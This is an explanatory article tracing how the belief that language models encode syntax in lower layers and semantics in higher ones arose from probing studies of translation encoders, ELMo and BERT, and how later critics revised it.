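# The belief that language models process syntax in lower layers and semantics in higher ones: how it formed and was revised

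## Layers, probes and the classical language-processing pipeline

The layer-order view is the claim that a language model handles grammar in its lower layers and meaning in its higher ones. A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them, and its layers are the successive stages of calculation between the input text and the prediction. Researchers began collecting evidence for the view around 2016. Niu, Lu and Penn disputed it in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), where they described it as widely accepted both among people who studied Google's BERT model and among people who built applications on it.

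The idea that layers followed a linguistic order was attractive because it promised to restore some of the labels that neural networks had removed. Older language software worked with features that a person could read, such as word classes and grammatical relations, and in principle a researcher could check how much weight a program gave to each. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, connect the rise of research into the insides of language networks to the loss of those features, since a network goes from text to output with nothing labeled in between. If the layers were ordered, anyone who wanted to know how a model had parsed a sentence would know roughly where to look. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, called what they found in BERT "interpretable and localizable". Engineers used the idea too. Belinkov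 (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, mentions a question-answering system whose designers had the lower layers process the question and the passage separately and joined the two only in the higher layers, because earlier studies had found that lower layers deal with local matters.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smaller of BERT's two standard versions, each vector has 768 entries. The layers then run in sequence, each updating every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, so a 12-layer model produces twelve hidden states per token, in addition to the initial vector.

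Most of the models relevant here are transformers, a design from 2017. Each transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes a set of weights for each token over the tokens in the text and uses them to blend in information from those tokens. The second, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Information from "river" can therefore reach the vector for "bank" only through attention.

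Both parts add their output to the existing vector; they don't replace it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Trace this back to the start and the hidden state at layer 5 turns out to be the token's original vector plus ten additions, two from each layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The name and the picture come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. (They also saw hints that some components do just that, by writing the negative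 of what is already there.) The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization. In BERT that step comes after each addition, so for BERT the running total is a slightly rougher description than for later models.

Three families of model recur in this history. ELMo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2018, is an older kind of network than the transformer. It reads a sentence word by word, once in each direction, and has only two layers above its word vectors. BERT, from the same year, is a transformer with 12 or 24 layers. Google trained it on 3.3 billion words of English, mainly to fill in masked words, so each token's vector can draw on the text to its left and right. GPT-style models predict the next token and can draw only on the text to the left. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers. Present-day chatbots descend from GPT-style models, which is one reason to ask whether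 results about BERT apply to them.

### One sentence through the classical pipeline

Researchers looked inside these models for an order that came from earlier software, which analyzed text in separate steps. Here is what each step would produce for the sentence "Maria sold her car in Boston", in the order Tenney and colleagues give.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Maria: proper noun; sold: past-tense verb; her: possessive pronoun; car: noun; in: preposition; Boston: proper noun |
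| Parsing | "Maria" is the subject of "sold"; "her car" is its object; "in Boston" modifies "sold" |
| Entity recognition | Maria: person; Boston: location |
| Semantic roles | In the event "sold", Maria is the seller, "her car" the thing sold, "in Boston" the place |
| Coreference | "her" refers to Maria |

The steps ran in sequence because later ones needed the output of earlier ones. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes how the leading semantic-role systems produced a parse tree, picked out the parts that belonged to a given verb, and then gave each part a role. A mistake in the tree carried over into the roles. In the example sentence, "in Boston" could describe the car rather than the sale. If the parser attaches it that way, the thing sold becomes "her car in Boston" and the sale no longer has a location. A role labeler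 that receives only this tree can't recover the other reading.

Practitioners knew this and worked around it. The best semantic-role system in Collobert and colleagues' comparison, from 2005, used six candidate parse trees for each sentence. It still scored about 78 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false labels. Part-of-speech taggers at the time labeled about 97% of words correctly.

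The order of steps in the pipeline also varied. Tenney and colleagues cited Stanford's CoreNLP as an example of a pipeline. *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes it as one of the most used packages of its kind. CoreNLP recognizes entities before it parses, and it has no semantic-role step. Collobert and colleagues count entity recognition as semantic and parsing as syntactic, so by their division CoreNLP performs a semantic step before a syntactic one.

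Niu and colleagues go further and call the belief in a single classical pipeline "rather naïve" as history. The pioneers of machine translation discussed separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but they held that each stage should commit to as little as possible, leaving ambiguity open until it could be resolved. On this account, the strict version arrived only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when language technologists relied heavily on classical logic and psychologists were arguing that the human mind processes sentences in separate modules. Its proponents began to qualify it almost immediately. By 1987, two psycholinguists were describing human language processing as "highly flexible" and "even opportunistic".

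When researchers claim that a network has rediscovered the pipeline, they are comparing the network with a simplified version of what engineers did. A model that kept two readings of "in Boston" open through several layers would depart from the pipeline diagram, but it would be doing what the early translation researchers recommended.

### How a probe works

The evidence for the layer-order view came mostly from probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic property from a model's hidden states. Researchers needed them because a hidden state is a long list of numbers, 768 in BERT-base, and nobody can read syntax off it by eye. Early papers also called probes "diagnostic classifiers" or "auxiliary prediction tasks". To probe BERT for parts of speech, for example, a researcher would train a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state at a given layer.

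1. Freeze the model, so that its weights can't change. Otherwise, as Tenney and colleagues note, training could rearrange the model's representations to suit the probe's task.
2. Run the model over text that people have already labeled, and save the hidden state of every word at one layer together with the word's correct tag. A standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles supplies about 912,000 training words and 45 tags.
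3. Train a classifier to predict the tag from the hidden state alone. A simple linear one needs a weight for each pairing of a vector entry with a tag, which for 768 entries and 45 tags makes 34,560 weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on labeled text that it did not train on.
5. Repeat for every other layer, with the same labels and the same kind of classifier, and compare.

In Belinkov's notation, a model *f* turns a text *x* into hidden states $f_\ell(x)$ at layer ℓ, and a probe *g* maps those hidden states to a property *z*. To compare layers, researchers keep *x*, *z* and the design of *g* constant and vary only ℓ. This produces a curve of accuracy against depth. Studies that assign syntax to a layer usually base the assignment on the curve's peak or a summary of its shape.

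Comparing layers also makes probe scores easier to interpret. A score such as 87.8%, Belinkov's example, can't be judged high or low without a baseline. Some studies used vectors from a network with random weights as the baseline, and found that a probe could extract a surprising amount of information even from those. Another layer of the same model can also serve as a baseline. Differences between layers may still not reflect the layers alone, because a probe with enough capacity can learn part of the task by itself. Researchers began to study this concern seriously in 2019.

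The procedure is still in daily use. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the current rule of thumb, that middle layers contain the most information. It also describes the usual way to improve on this rule, a sweep that trains one probe per layer and often one for every position in the text as well.

### What "layer 5 does syntax" can mean

Someone who has run such a sweep and found a peak at layer 5 may report that "layer 5 does syntax". The sentence can make at least four different claims:

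- **Presence:** the hidden states at layer 5 contain information about syntax.
- **Accessibility:** a simple probe extracts that information more easily from layer 5 than from other layers.
- **Computation:** layer 5 is where the model works the syntax out.
- **Dependence:** the model's output depends on the syntactic information at layer 5, so that changing the information there would change the output.

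The claim that a layer contains syntactic information is very weak. The words of a sentence, in order, already contain whatever a reader needs to parse it, and every layer's hidden states are calculated from those words. Together, those states can't hold more information about the grammar than the sentence did, an argument that Niu and colleagues cite from earlier critics of probing. If containing the information were enough, the input would count as processing syntax as well as layer 5 does. A single token's hidden state can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

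The curve of a sweep measures accessibility, or how easily a probe can extract a property from each layer. This helps a developer who wants to read grammatical information out of a model choose the layer where it comes out most easily. Belinkov thinks that well-controlled probes can support relative claims about how extractable a property is, but that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend. Accessibility also depends on the probe as well as the layer, so it may peak at a different layer of the same model when measured with a different kind of probe.

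Information that a probe can read at one layer may have been computed at an earlier one, because the residual stream carries information forward. If layer 2 identifies "Maria" as the subject, that information may still be there for a probe to find at layer 5. Even a rise in accuracy between layers 4 and 5 is ambiguous, since layer 5 may have computed something new or may have removed other material that interfered with the probe. Barez and colleagues make a related point about attempts to assign functions to particular layers or components: finding where information is most decodable, or most influential, doesn't reveal how the model computes it, and a transformer may process the same information redundantly in several places.

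A probe's score doesn't measure how the rest of the model uses a hidden state. Tenney and colleagues made this point in their BERT paper, as Belinkov and Glass had the year before. In Belinkov and Glass's example, a probe could predict tense from a translation system's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the system's translations had the right tense. The direct test of dependence is an intervention, in which the researcher alters a hidden state partway through the model and checks whether the output changes.

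Interventions have since shown that probes can recover information that a model's answer doesn't depend on, and can miss information that it does depend on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied transformers that count objects in images, where the tokens are pieces of the image. In the final layer, a probe could accurately recover the count from the tokens showing the objects, but replacing those tokens' hidden states did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

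In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) report a wide gap between the layers where Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta, encodes information and the layers where it uses it. They had the model play both sides of 28 conversations between people of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against a chance level of 25%, and fell to nearly chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise, and added the difference between their hidden states to one conversation's hidden state at a chosen layer. On a scale where 1 means the change carries through fully to the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

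Some of that rise is due to the method, since a change made near the last layer passes through few remaining layers, and the scale itself relies on a probe. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is harder to attribute to the method. Changes made there left the model's five most likely next tokens almost unchanged, while late changes replaced about one in three of them. These results come from one model and a small set of artificial conversations.

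Some philosophers would define representation partly by how a system uses information. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property only if, among other conditions, the system uses the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every claim about representation to a particular task and so makes it less general. For example, BERT's output might depend on the syntax at layer 5 when it fills in a missing verb but hardly at all when it fills in a missing name. The claim that "layer 5 does syntax" would then need to specify the task.

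## First evidence from translation models and ELMo, 2016 to 2018

Researchers already expected to find grammar in lower layers and meaning in higher ones when Google released BERT in 2018. They had probed translation systems and ELMo and reported roughly this order. Engineers had also begun to design networks to handle grammatical tasks in the lower layers.

### Networks built in pipeline order

In *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016) trained a three-layer LSTM, the same kind of network as ELMo, on two tasks at once. One task was part-of-speech tagging. The other was either chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, or supertagging, which gives each word a detailed grammatical category. The second task always used layer 3, and they varied which layer the part-of-speech task used.

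| Part-of-speech task | Chunking score | Supertagging score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.28 | 91.04 |
| At layer 3 | 95.30 | 92.94 |
| At layer 1 | 95.56 | 93.26 |

Moving the part-of-speech task from layer 3 to layer 1 added about 0.3 points in both cases. For supertagging, most of the improvement came from adding that task, regardless of layer.

Søgaard and Goldberg concluded that low-level tasks belong in low layers, where higher-level tasks can build on them. But adding part-of-speech tagging may have helped partly by keeping the network from memorizing noise. They gave the training data random labels and checked how well each network could fit them. A network trained only on chunking beat the chance rate by 30%. With tagging added at layer 3, the margin fell to 3%, and with tagging at layer 1, it disappeared. Training on several tasks also helped only with grammatical tasks, and brought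 no improvement when they tried entity recognition and broad categories of word meaning.

Hashimoto, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *A Joint Many-Task Model*, took the idea further by building something close to the classical pipeline inside a single network. Its five LSTM layers handled, from the bottom up, part-of-speech tagging, chunking, parsing, judging how related two sentences are, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each layer received the hidden states from the layer below and the labels predicted for the lower tasks. Unlike in a pipeline, training on the higher tasks also adjusted the lower layers, and they report that both the lower and higher tasks benefited. The model set new records on four of the five tasks.

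In both systems, the researchers chose the order. Their results show that a network can work well with this order, but not whether a network trained only to translate or to predict words would develop the same one. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, did not mention this difference. It cited both systems as earlier work showing that "different layers of deep biRNNs encode different types of information" (biRNNs are networks that read text in both directions).

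### Translation encoders

The first comparisons of layers in networks that nobody had arranged in this way came from machine translation. Translation systems of the period had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight probed the encoders of an English–French and an English–German system and, according to Belinkov and Glass, found local features in the lower layer and more global, abstract information in the upper one. The information in both layers was syntactic, some of it about single words and some about whole sentences.

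A year later, in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained two-layer systems on translated TED talks and probed the encoders for parts of speech and finer grammatical markings. The probes did better on layer 1 than on layer 2 in every language tested. Yet systems with two layers translated better than systems with one. For Arabic to Hebrew, the second layer added 1.11 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. It added 0.56 points when the system built its word vectors from characters. Because the second layer helped translation but not the prediction of word structure, Belinkov and colleagues inferred that it was probably focusing on word meaning.

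They worded this cautiously ("intuitively, it seems") and had no test of meaning. A second layer could improve translation in many other ways, such as by handling word order. BLEU is also a poor guide to probe results. Belinkov and Glass describe a 2018 comparison in which systems that translated better scored worse on tests of their sentence representations.

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) ran the missing test in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. They used 66 semantic tags, which distinguish between uses of a word that share a part-of-speech tag. For example, "herself" has the same part of speech in "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", but its semantic tag is reflexive in the first and emphatic in the second. The difference matters when translating into Spanish, which uses *se* in the first sentence and *misma* in the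 second.

They trained four-layer systems to translate two million English sentences from United Nations documents into five languages, then probed each layer of the English encoder for both kinds of tag. These are the accuracies, in percent, at the first and last layers:

| Translating into | Part of speech, layer 1 | Part of speech, layer 4 | Semantic tags, layer 1 | Semantic tags, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
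| Arabic | 92.4 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Spanish | 91.9 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| French | 92.1 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 92.1 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Chinese | 91.5 | 90.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

Belinkov and colleagues write in their abstract that higher layers are "better at learning semantics" and that part-of-speech tagging usually works best from lower layers. Their table gives weak support for the first claim and almost none for the second. Between layers 1 and 4, semantic tagging improved by 0.4 points on average, with no improvement when the target language was Chinese. Part-of-speech tagging fell by 0.1 points on average, but for Spanish and French it was best at layer 4, and it gained as much there as semantic tagging did for Arabic. They call this result "partially consistent" with earlier work and suggest that the upper layers may keep more part-of-speech information when the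 target language resembles English.

Most of the encoder's contribution to semantic and part-of-speech tagging came from its first layer. Between the word vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding sentence, and layer 1, semantic tagging scores rose by 6 points and part-of-speech tagging scores by 4.

The differences higher up were still statistically significant for semantic tags in every language except Chinese. In a test set of 265,500 words, though, even a gain of 0.4 points, or about a thousand words, can easily pass a significance test. The part-of-speech scores also look less impressive given that a lookup table assigning each word its most frequent tag scored 91.95%, almost exactly the average for layer 1. The same kind of table scored only 82% for semantic tags, so the probes for those tags were using some information from context.

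A better encoder, which read the sentence in both directions, gave results closer to the claim. Semantic tagging accuracy rose from 91.3% at layer 1 to 91.9% at layer 4, while part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.8%. But when Belinkov and colleagues trained a system to reproduce its English input instead of translating it, both scores fell by more than two points between layers 1 and 4, so depth alone doesn't guarantee an order among layers.

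The results for individual tags are more informative than the averages, because they suggest that the upper layer helped most with tags that need wide context, not with semantic tags in general. The largest gain at layer 4 was in discourse relations, such as telling an "and" that joins two clauses from an "and" that joins two nouns, which requires looking at a long stretch of the sentence. Layer 1 did better on words for necessity, possibility and negation, although their meaning is as abstract as anything in the tag set. Belinkov and colleagues point out that there are only a few such words ("not", "must", "might") and that a classifier can memorize them. The two layers did not differ significantly on names of people, places and organizations.

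Some of the remaining difference may come from errors in the reference labels. Belinkov and colleagues printed the first three test cases in which layer 1's label for "and" matched the reference and layer 4's did not. In two of them, the reference label was clearly wrong and layer 4 was right.

### ELMo's two layers

ELMo brought the idea to language models. In the paper's introduction, Peters and colleagues write that the higher layer captures how a word's meaning depends on context, while the lower layer models aspects of syntax. As evidence, they showed that hidden states from the higher layer did well at word-sense disambiguation, which means choosing the right dictionary sense for a word such as "bank". Those from the lower layer did well at part-of-speech tagging, where a linear classifier came close to the best systems of the day. Both tests concern single words and don't involve parse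 trees or the relations between a verb and its participants, so the claims about syntax and semantics each rested on one fairly narrow task. Later work with control tasks also complicated the comparison between the two layers.

Peters and colleagues had a practical reason to care about the difference. Earlier systems had passed only the top layer of a pretrained network to the program that used it. ELMo passed on a blend of the word vector and both layers:

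$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for word *k* at layer *j*, where layer 0 is the word vector, and γ scales the result. The mixing weights $s_j$ are positive, add up to 1, and are learned separately for each task. Later studies of BERT treated weights like these as evidence about which layers hold a model's linguistic knowledge.

If the layers specialize strongly, a task should benefit from choosing its own blend of them. Peters and colleagues tested this on question answering, sentence inference and semantic roles. On question answering, a system without ELMo scored 80.8, and adding only ELMo's top layer raised the score to 84.7. A blend of layers reached 85.0 when a penalty kept the weights nearly equal, and 85.2 when the weights were freer. Freer weights added 0.2 points on each of the other two tasks as well. In their abstract, Peters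 and colleagues call access to the network's inner layers "crucial". Across the three tasks, that access added between 0.4 and 0.7 points over the top layer alone.

### Three kinds of network compared

Most of the earlier evidence came from LSTMs. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) tested whether other designs showed the same order. They trained a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network on the same billion words of English, and also used the original two-layer ELMo. A convolutional network combines each word with a small window of neighbors, so each higher layer draws on a wider stretch of the sentence. All the models predicted words in both directions, about equally well.

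The first test used analogies to examine the word vectors at the bottom of the model, before any context enters. Some analogies were grammatical (*bird* is to *birds* as *goat* is to *goats*), and others were about meaning (*Athens* is to *Greece* as *Oslo* is to *Norway*).

| Source of the word vectors | Grammatical analogies, % correct | Meaning analogies, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a standard set of word vectors | 77.9 | 79.2 |
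| Letter sequences only | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| Four-layer LSTM | 74.2 | 11.5 |
| Transformer | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| Convolutional network | 83.6 | 26.3 |

Peters and colleagues describe this bottom layer as "exclusively" morphological, meaning that it encodes only the forms of words. That description fits the LSTM fairly well but not the transformer, whose bottom layer solved almost half of the analogies about word meaning, while vectors built from spelling alone solved one in two hundred.

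They then trained a linear probe for part-of-speech tagging on each of the layers above. The best layer was the first in the LSTM, the second in the transformer and the third in the convolutional network. The models' accuracies were between 97.2% and 97.4%, so no design did much better than another.

To test for phrase structure, they represented each stretch of words by combining the hidden states of its first and last words, and trained a linear classifier to predict what kind of phrase it was, if any. They then assembled the predictions into a tree. The best layers had F1 scores close to 80, compared with 18.1 for GloVe vectors, so the models had learned a lot about phrases. These layers were "at or above" the best layers for part-of-speech tagging, so the same layer may have been best for both tasks in some models.

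The third test, coreference, needed no trained classifier. Peters and colleagues took 904 sentences containing a pronoun and the noun it referred to. They subtracted the average hidden state of the surrounding phrase from the pronoun's hidden state, because local syntax otherwise dominated the comparison. They then picked the noun whose hidden state was most similar to the result, considering only earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in number. In each model, the best layer was near the top and found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases. Always choosing the first matching noun would have scored 47%, and a purpose-built coreference system scored 64%.

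This is the strongest pre-BERT evidence for a layer order. The same sequence (parts of speech, then phrases, then coreference) appeared in three quite different designs, and the coreference result can't be explained by a probe learning the task itself. However, that test had only 904 sentences, so the sampling error on a single accuracy is about three points either way. The tests also used different methods, so the layers where their results peak are not strictly comparable.

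Other results in the same paper fit the order less well. Peters and colleagues plotted an example sentence in which the LSTM's top layer grouped the verbs together, which they took as a sign of part-of-speech information. They also looked at the mixing weights learned for each task. Sentence inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, depends on meaning, yet with the transformer it drew mostly on the word vectors and the first layer. One possible reason is that the inference program had its own LSTM layers and could work out the context itself. If so, the weights reflect the program as much as the transformer.

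### Meaning or distance

The three tests also differ in how much of the sentence they require. A word's part of speech usually depends on its immediate neighbors, a phrase covers several words, and a pronoun may be far from the noun it refers to. Peters and colleagues explain their results the same way, saying that phrase structure needs wider context than word classes do and that coreference tends to be less local than phrase structure. Their abstract contrasts "local syntax" with "longer range semantics", which changes both the type of information and its range. Separating the two would also require tests of long-range syntax and short-range semantics.

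Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, used each layer of a network to predict a word's part of speech and the labels of the first, second and third phrases that enclose it in the parse tree. In "Maria sold her car in Boston", the word "car" is a noun inside the noun phrase "her car", which is inside the verb phrase "sold her car in Boston", which is inside the sentence. They tested networks trained on parsing, semantic roles, translation and language modeling. In all of them, labels from higher in the tree corresponded to higher layers. All four labels are syntactic, so syntax alone can produce an order from low to high layers, and these results give no reason to reserve the upper layers for meaning.

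Distance also makes the comparison with image networks attractive. Peters and colleagues likened their layers to those of the image classifiers that Zeiler and Fergus had studied in 2014, and hoped that language researchers could reuse pretrained layers as vision researchers did. In those classifiers, each layer applies learned filters to the output of the previous one. A unit near the bottom responds to a small patch of the image and a unit near the top to a large region, so some progression from local to global is built in. The same is true of the convolutional language model, which Peters and colleagues gave 16 layers so that the top would cover a wide span of text. In a transformer, attention in the first layer can already reach distant words. If a transformer still handles nearby relations first, it has learned to do so, which makes its result more interesting than the convolutional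 one, although it is still a result about distance.

By the end of 2018, Belinkov and Glass had listed the "hierarchical nature of the learned representations" as a theme running through several studies. Their examples included Shi and colleagues' findings on local and global syntax, Blevins and colleagues' findings on tree depth, and a speech model whose lower layers carried more information about the sounds of words. Each of these three studies found an order across layers, but the orders involved different properties, and none went from syntax to semantics.

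Syntax also did not always come early. A later survey, *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), agrees that ELMo's first layer is more syntactic than its second, but reports that in transformer translation systems the most syntactic layers are at the top of the encoder. The survey adds that these layers are in the middle of the whole system, since the encoder is only its first half.

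## The 2019 finding that BERT follows the pipeline order

The 2018 comparison of three kinds of network used a different test for each linguistic property. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues applied a single procedure to BERT for eight tasks and reported that the tasks appeared across its layers in the order of the classical pipeline.

### Edge probing

The procedure came from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper that Tenney, Das and Pavlick had written with a larger group. The paper named it edge probing because it breaks the annotation of a sentence into separate labeled links, or edges. Each edge attaches to one or two stretches of words, called spans. The probe receives the spans and has to predict the label.

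The table illustrates this with the sentence "Maria sold her car in Boston". That sentence has no obvious relation for the last task, so the last row uses an example from the companion paper, in which water pressure causes a burst. The two columns on the right give F1 scores for BERT-large, the 24-layer version, first when the probe uses only the word vectors and then when it can use every layer.

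| Task | Spans | Label | Word vectors only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "car" | noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "her car" | noun phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "Maria", "sold" | subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Boston" | place | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | "sold", "her car" | thing sold | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "her", "Maria" | same person | 75.7 | 91.4 |
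| Semantic proto-roles | "sold", "Maria" | aware of the event, and so on | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | "burst", "pressure" | cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Constituents describe a parse as phrases, and dependencies describe it as links between words. Proto-roles list properties of a participant, such as whether it was aware of what happened or still existed afterwards. The scores here are for the first of the companion paper's two sets of proto-role data. Proto-roles and relations test the wider idea that models process meaning in later layers, though neither is a step in the classical pipeline.

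The probe receives only the hidden states inside its spans. When it labels "her car" as the thing sold, its input is the vectors for "sold" and "her car", so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through BERT's layers. The probe takes a weighted average of the vectors in each span, joins the two averages and passes them to a small neural network, which outputs a yes-or-no prediction for every possible label. Its scores are not comparable with a parser's, because the probe is given the correct spans and a parser has to find the phrases before labeling them.

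The companion paper mainly concluded that, as whole networks, models such as ELMo and BERT improved on plain word vectors mostly in syntax and less in meaning. Relations were an exception, and BERT-large gained 26 points on them. But many relations are easy to guess from a single word, such as "caused". Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the plain word vectors gave the probe more than 70% of the improvement that ELMo brought. The researchers had chosen the task because it required reasoning about meaning, but it largely tested whether the right keyword was present.

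They also tested how much context the probe needed. A probe that used ELMo's word vectors and two neighboring words on each side reached 80–90% of ELMo's performance on parts of speech, dependencies and the main semantic roles. It fell further short on coreference, proto-roles and less central roles, such as purpose or cause. As in the earlier studies, the more semantic tasks in this suite therefore also tend to depend on more distant words. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the BERT results but rejected the pipeline interpretation for this reason.

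A probe that used only BERT-large's top layer and the word vectors scored 80.1 on constituents, while one that could blend all the layers scored 87.0. This result led directly to the question of layers, because much of the useful information had to be in the intermediate ones.

### Mixing weights and expected layers

Tenney and colleagues looked for it in two ways. The first was to let a probe see all the layers and check which ones it drew on. For token *i* and task τ, the probe's input is

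$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau^{(\ell)} = \frac{e^{a_\tau^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a_\tau^{(k)}}}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the word vector, and *L* is the number of layers. As in ELMo's blend, $\gamma_\tau$ is a scaling factor and the $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are the mixing weights. Training the probe on its task also adjusts $\gamma_\tau$ and the numbers $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$, one per layer, which the second formula (the softmax function) turns into the mixing weights.

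To summarize the weights, they calculated a center of gravity, which is the average layer that the probe draws on:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

A probe that puts half its weight on layer 10 and half on layer 14 has a center of gravity of 12. So does a probe that weights all 25 sets of vectors in BERT-large equally.

Mixing weights don't reveal at which layer a probe could first have given the right answer. For that, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task. The first, $P_\tau^{(0)}$, sees only the word vectors, the next also sees layer 1, and so on up to $P_\tau^{(L)}$, which sees everything. For BERT-large that makes 25 probes per task. They preferred this to probing each layer separately because information may be spread over several layers, and because a model may discard at a higher layer what it had at a lower one. The differential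 score is the improvement that comes with each added layer:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Score means F1. The expected layer is then the average layer at which improvement occurs, weighted by the size of each improvement:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{1 \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2 \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + L \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

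The denominator is the total gain from layer 0 to layer *L*. Both sums start at layer 1, so they exclude whatever the probe can do with word vectors alone. They also exclude the cases it still gets wrong at layer *L*.

An average of this kind can hide very different patterns. Suppose that one task makes 80% of its improvement at layer 1 and the remaining 20% at layer 20:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 20 = 4.8$$

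A second task makes 20% of its improvement at layer 4 and 80% at layer 5:

$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.8$$

The two tasks have the same expected layer. It describes the second task well, but for the first task it falls in a part of the network where nothing happened, and it doesn't show that the work started in early layers and finished in late ones.

Drops in performance can also distort a task's expected layer. Adding a layer can make a probe worse by supplying features that distract it in training, which Tenney and colleagues saw mainly in the last layer or two. The calculation counts a drop as a negative improvement and weights it by layer number, so even a small drop near the top can shift the result substantially. If a task gained ten points at layer 5 and lost one at layer 24, its expected layer would be (50 − 24) / 9, or about 2.9, although the only improvement came at layer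 5.

Researchers still use the metric. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which traces how models build syntactic structure, restates the formula and describes the result as the layer where the relevant information is "predominantly captured". That description is accurate for a task like the second one above, whose gains are close together, but not for the first.

### The order in BERT

These are the results for BERT-large, arranged by expected layer.

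| Task | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |

Tenney and colleagues describe a consistent trend in both metrics, from parts of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. The expected layers of those five tasks fall in exactly that order. If every order were equally likely, this one would come up once in 120 times, so the result calls for an explanation, which could be the type of information, the distance between words or the difficulty of the task. Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base, where each task tended to concentrate at about the same relative depth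 as in the larger model.

The centers of gravity support the trend less well. Semantic roles come slightly before dependencies, though only by about a tenth of a layer. Relations and proto-roles fit the trend even less well. They are among the most semantic tasks in the set but come before constituents, because their mixing weights are nearly uniform, and uniform weights give a center of gravity of 12 whatever the task. Parts of speech also have a center of gravity close to 12, but because their weights are concentrated around the middle of the network.

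Tenney and colleagues measured this concentration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which is zero when every layer has the same weight and grows as a few layers dominate. Syntactic tasks had higher values. For relations and proto-roles, the probe improved gradually through nearly all the layers. For entities, it got many right at layer 1 and then improved slowly over many layers, perhaps because finer distinctions, such as that between a city and an organization named after it, need more context. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has trouble representing these semantic properties or whether they are just harder to localize.

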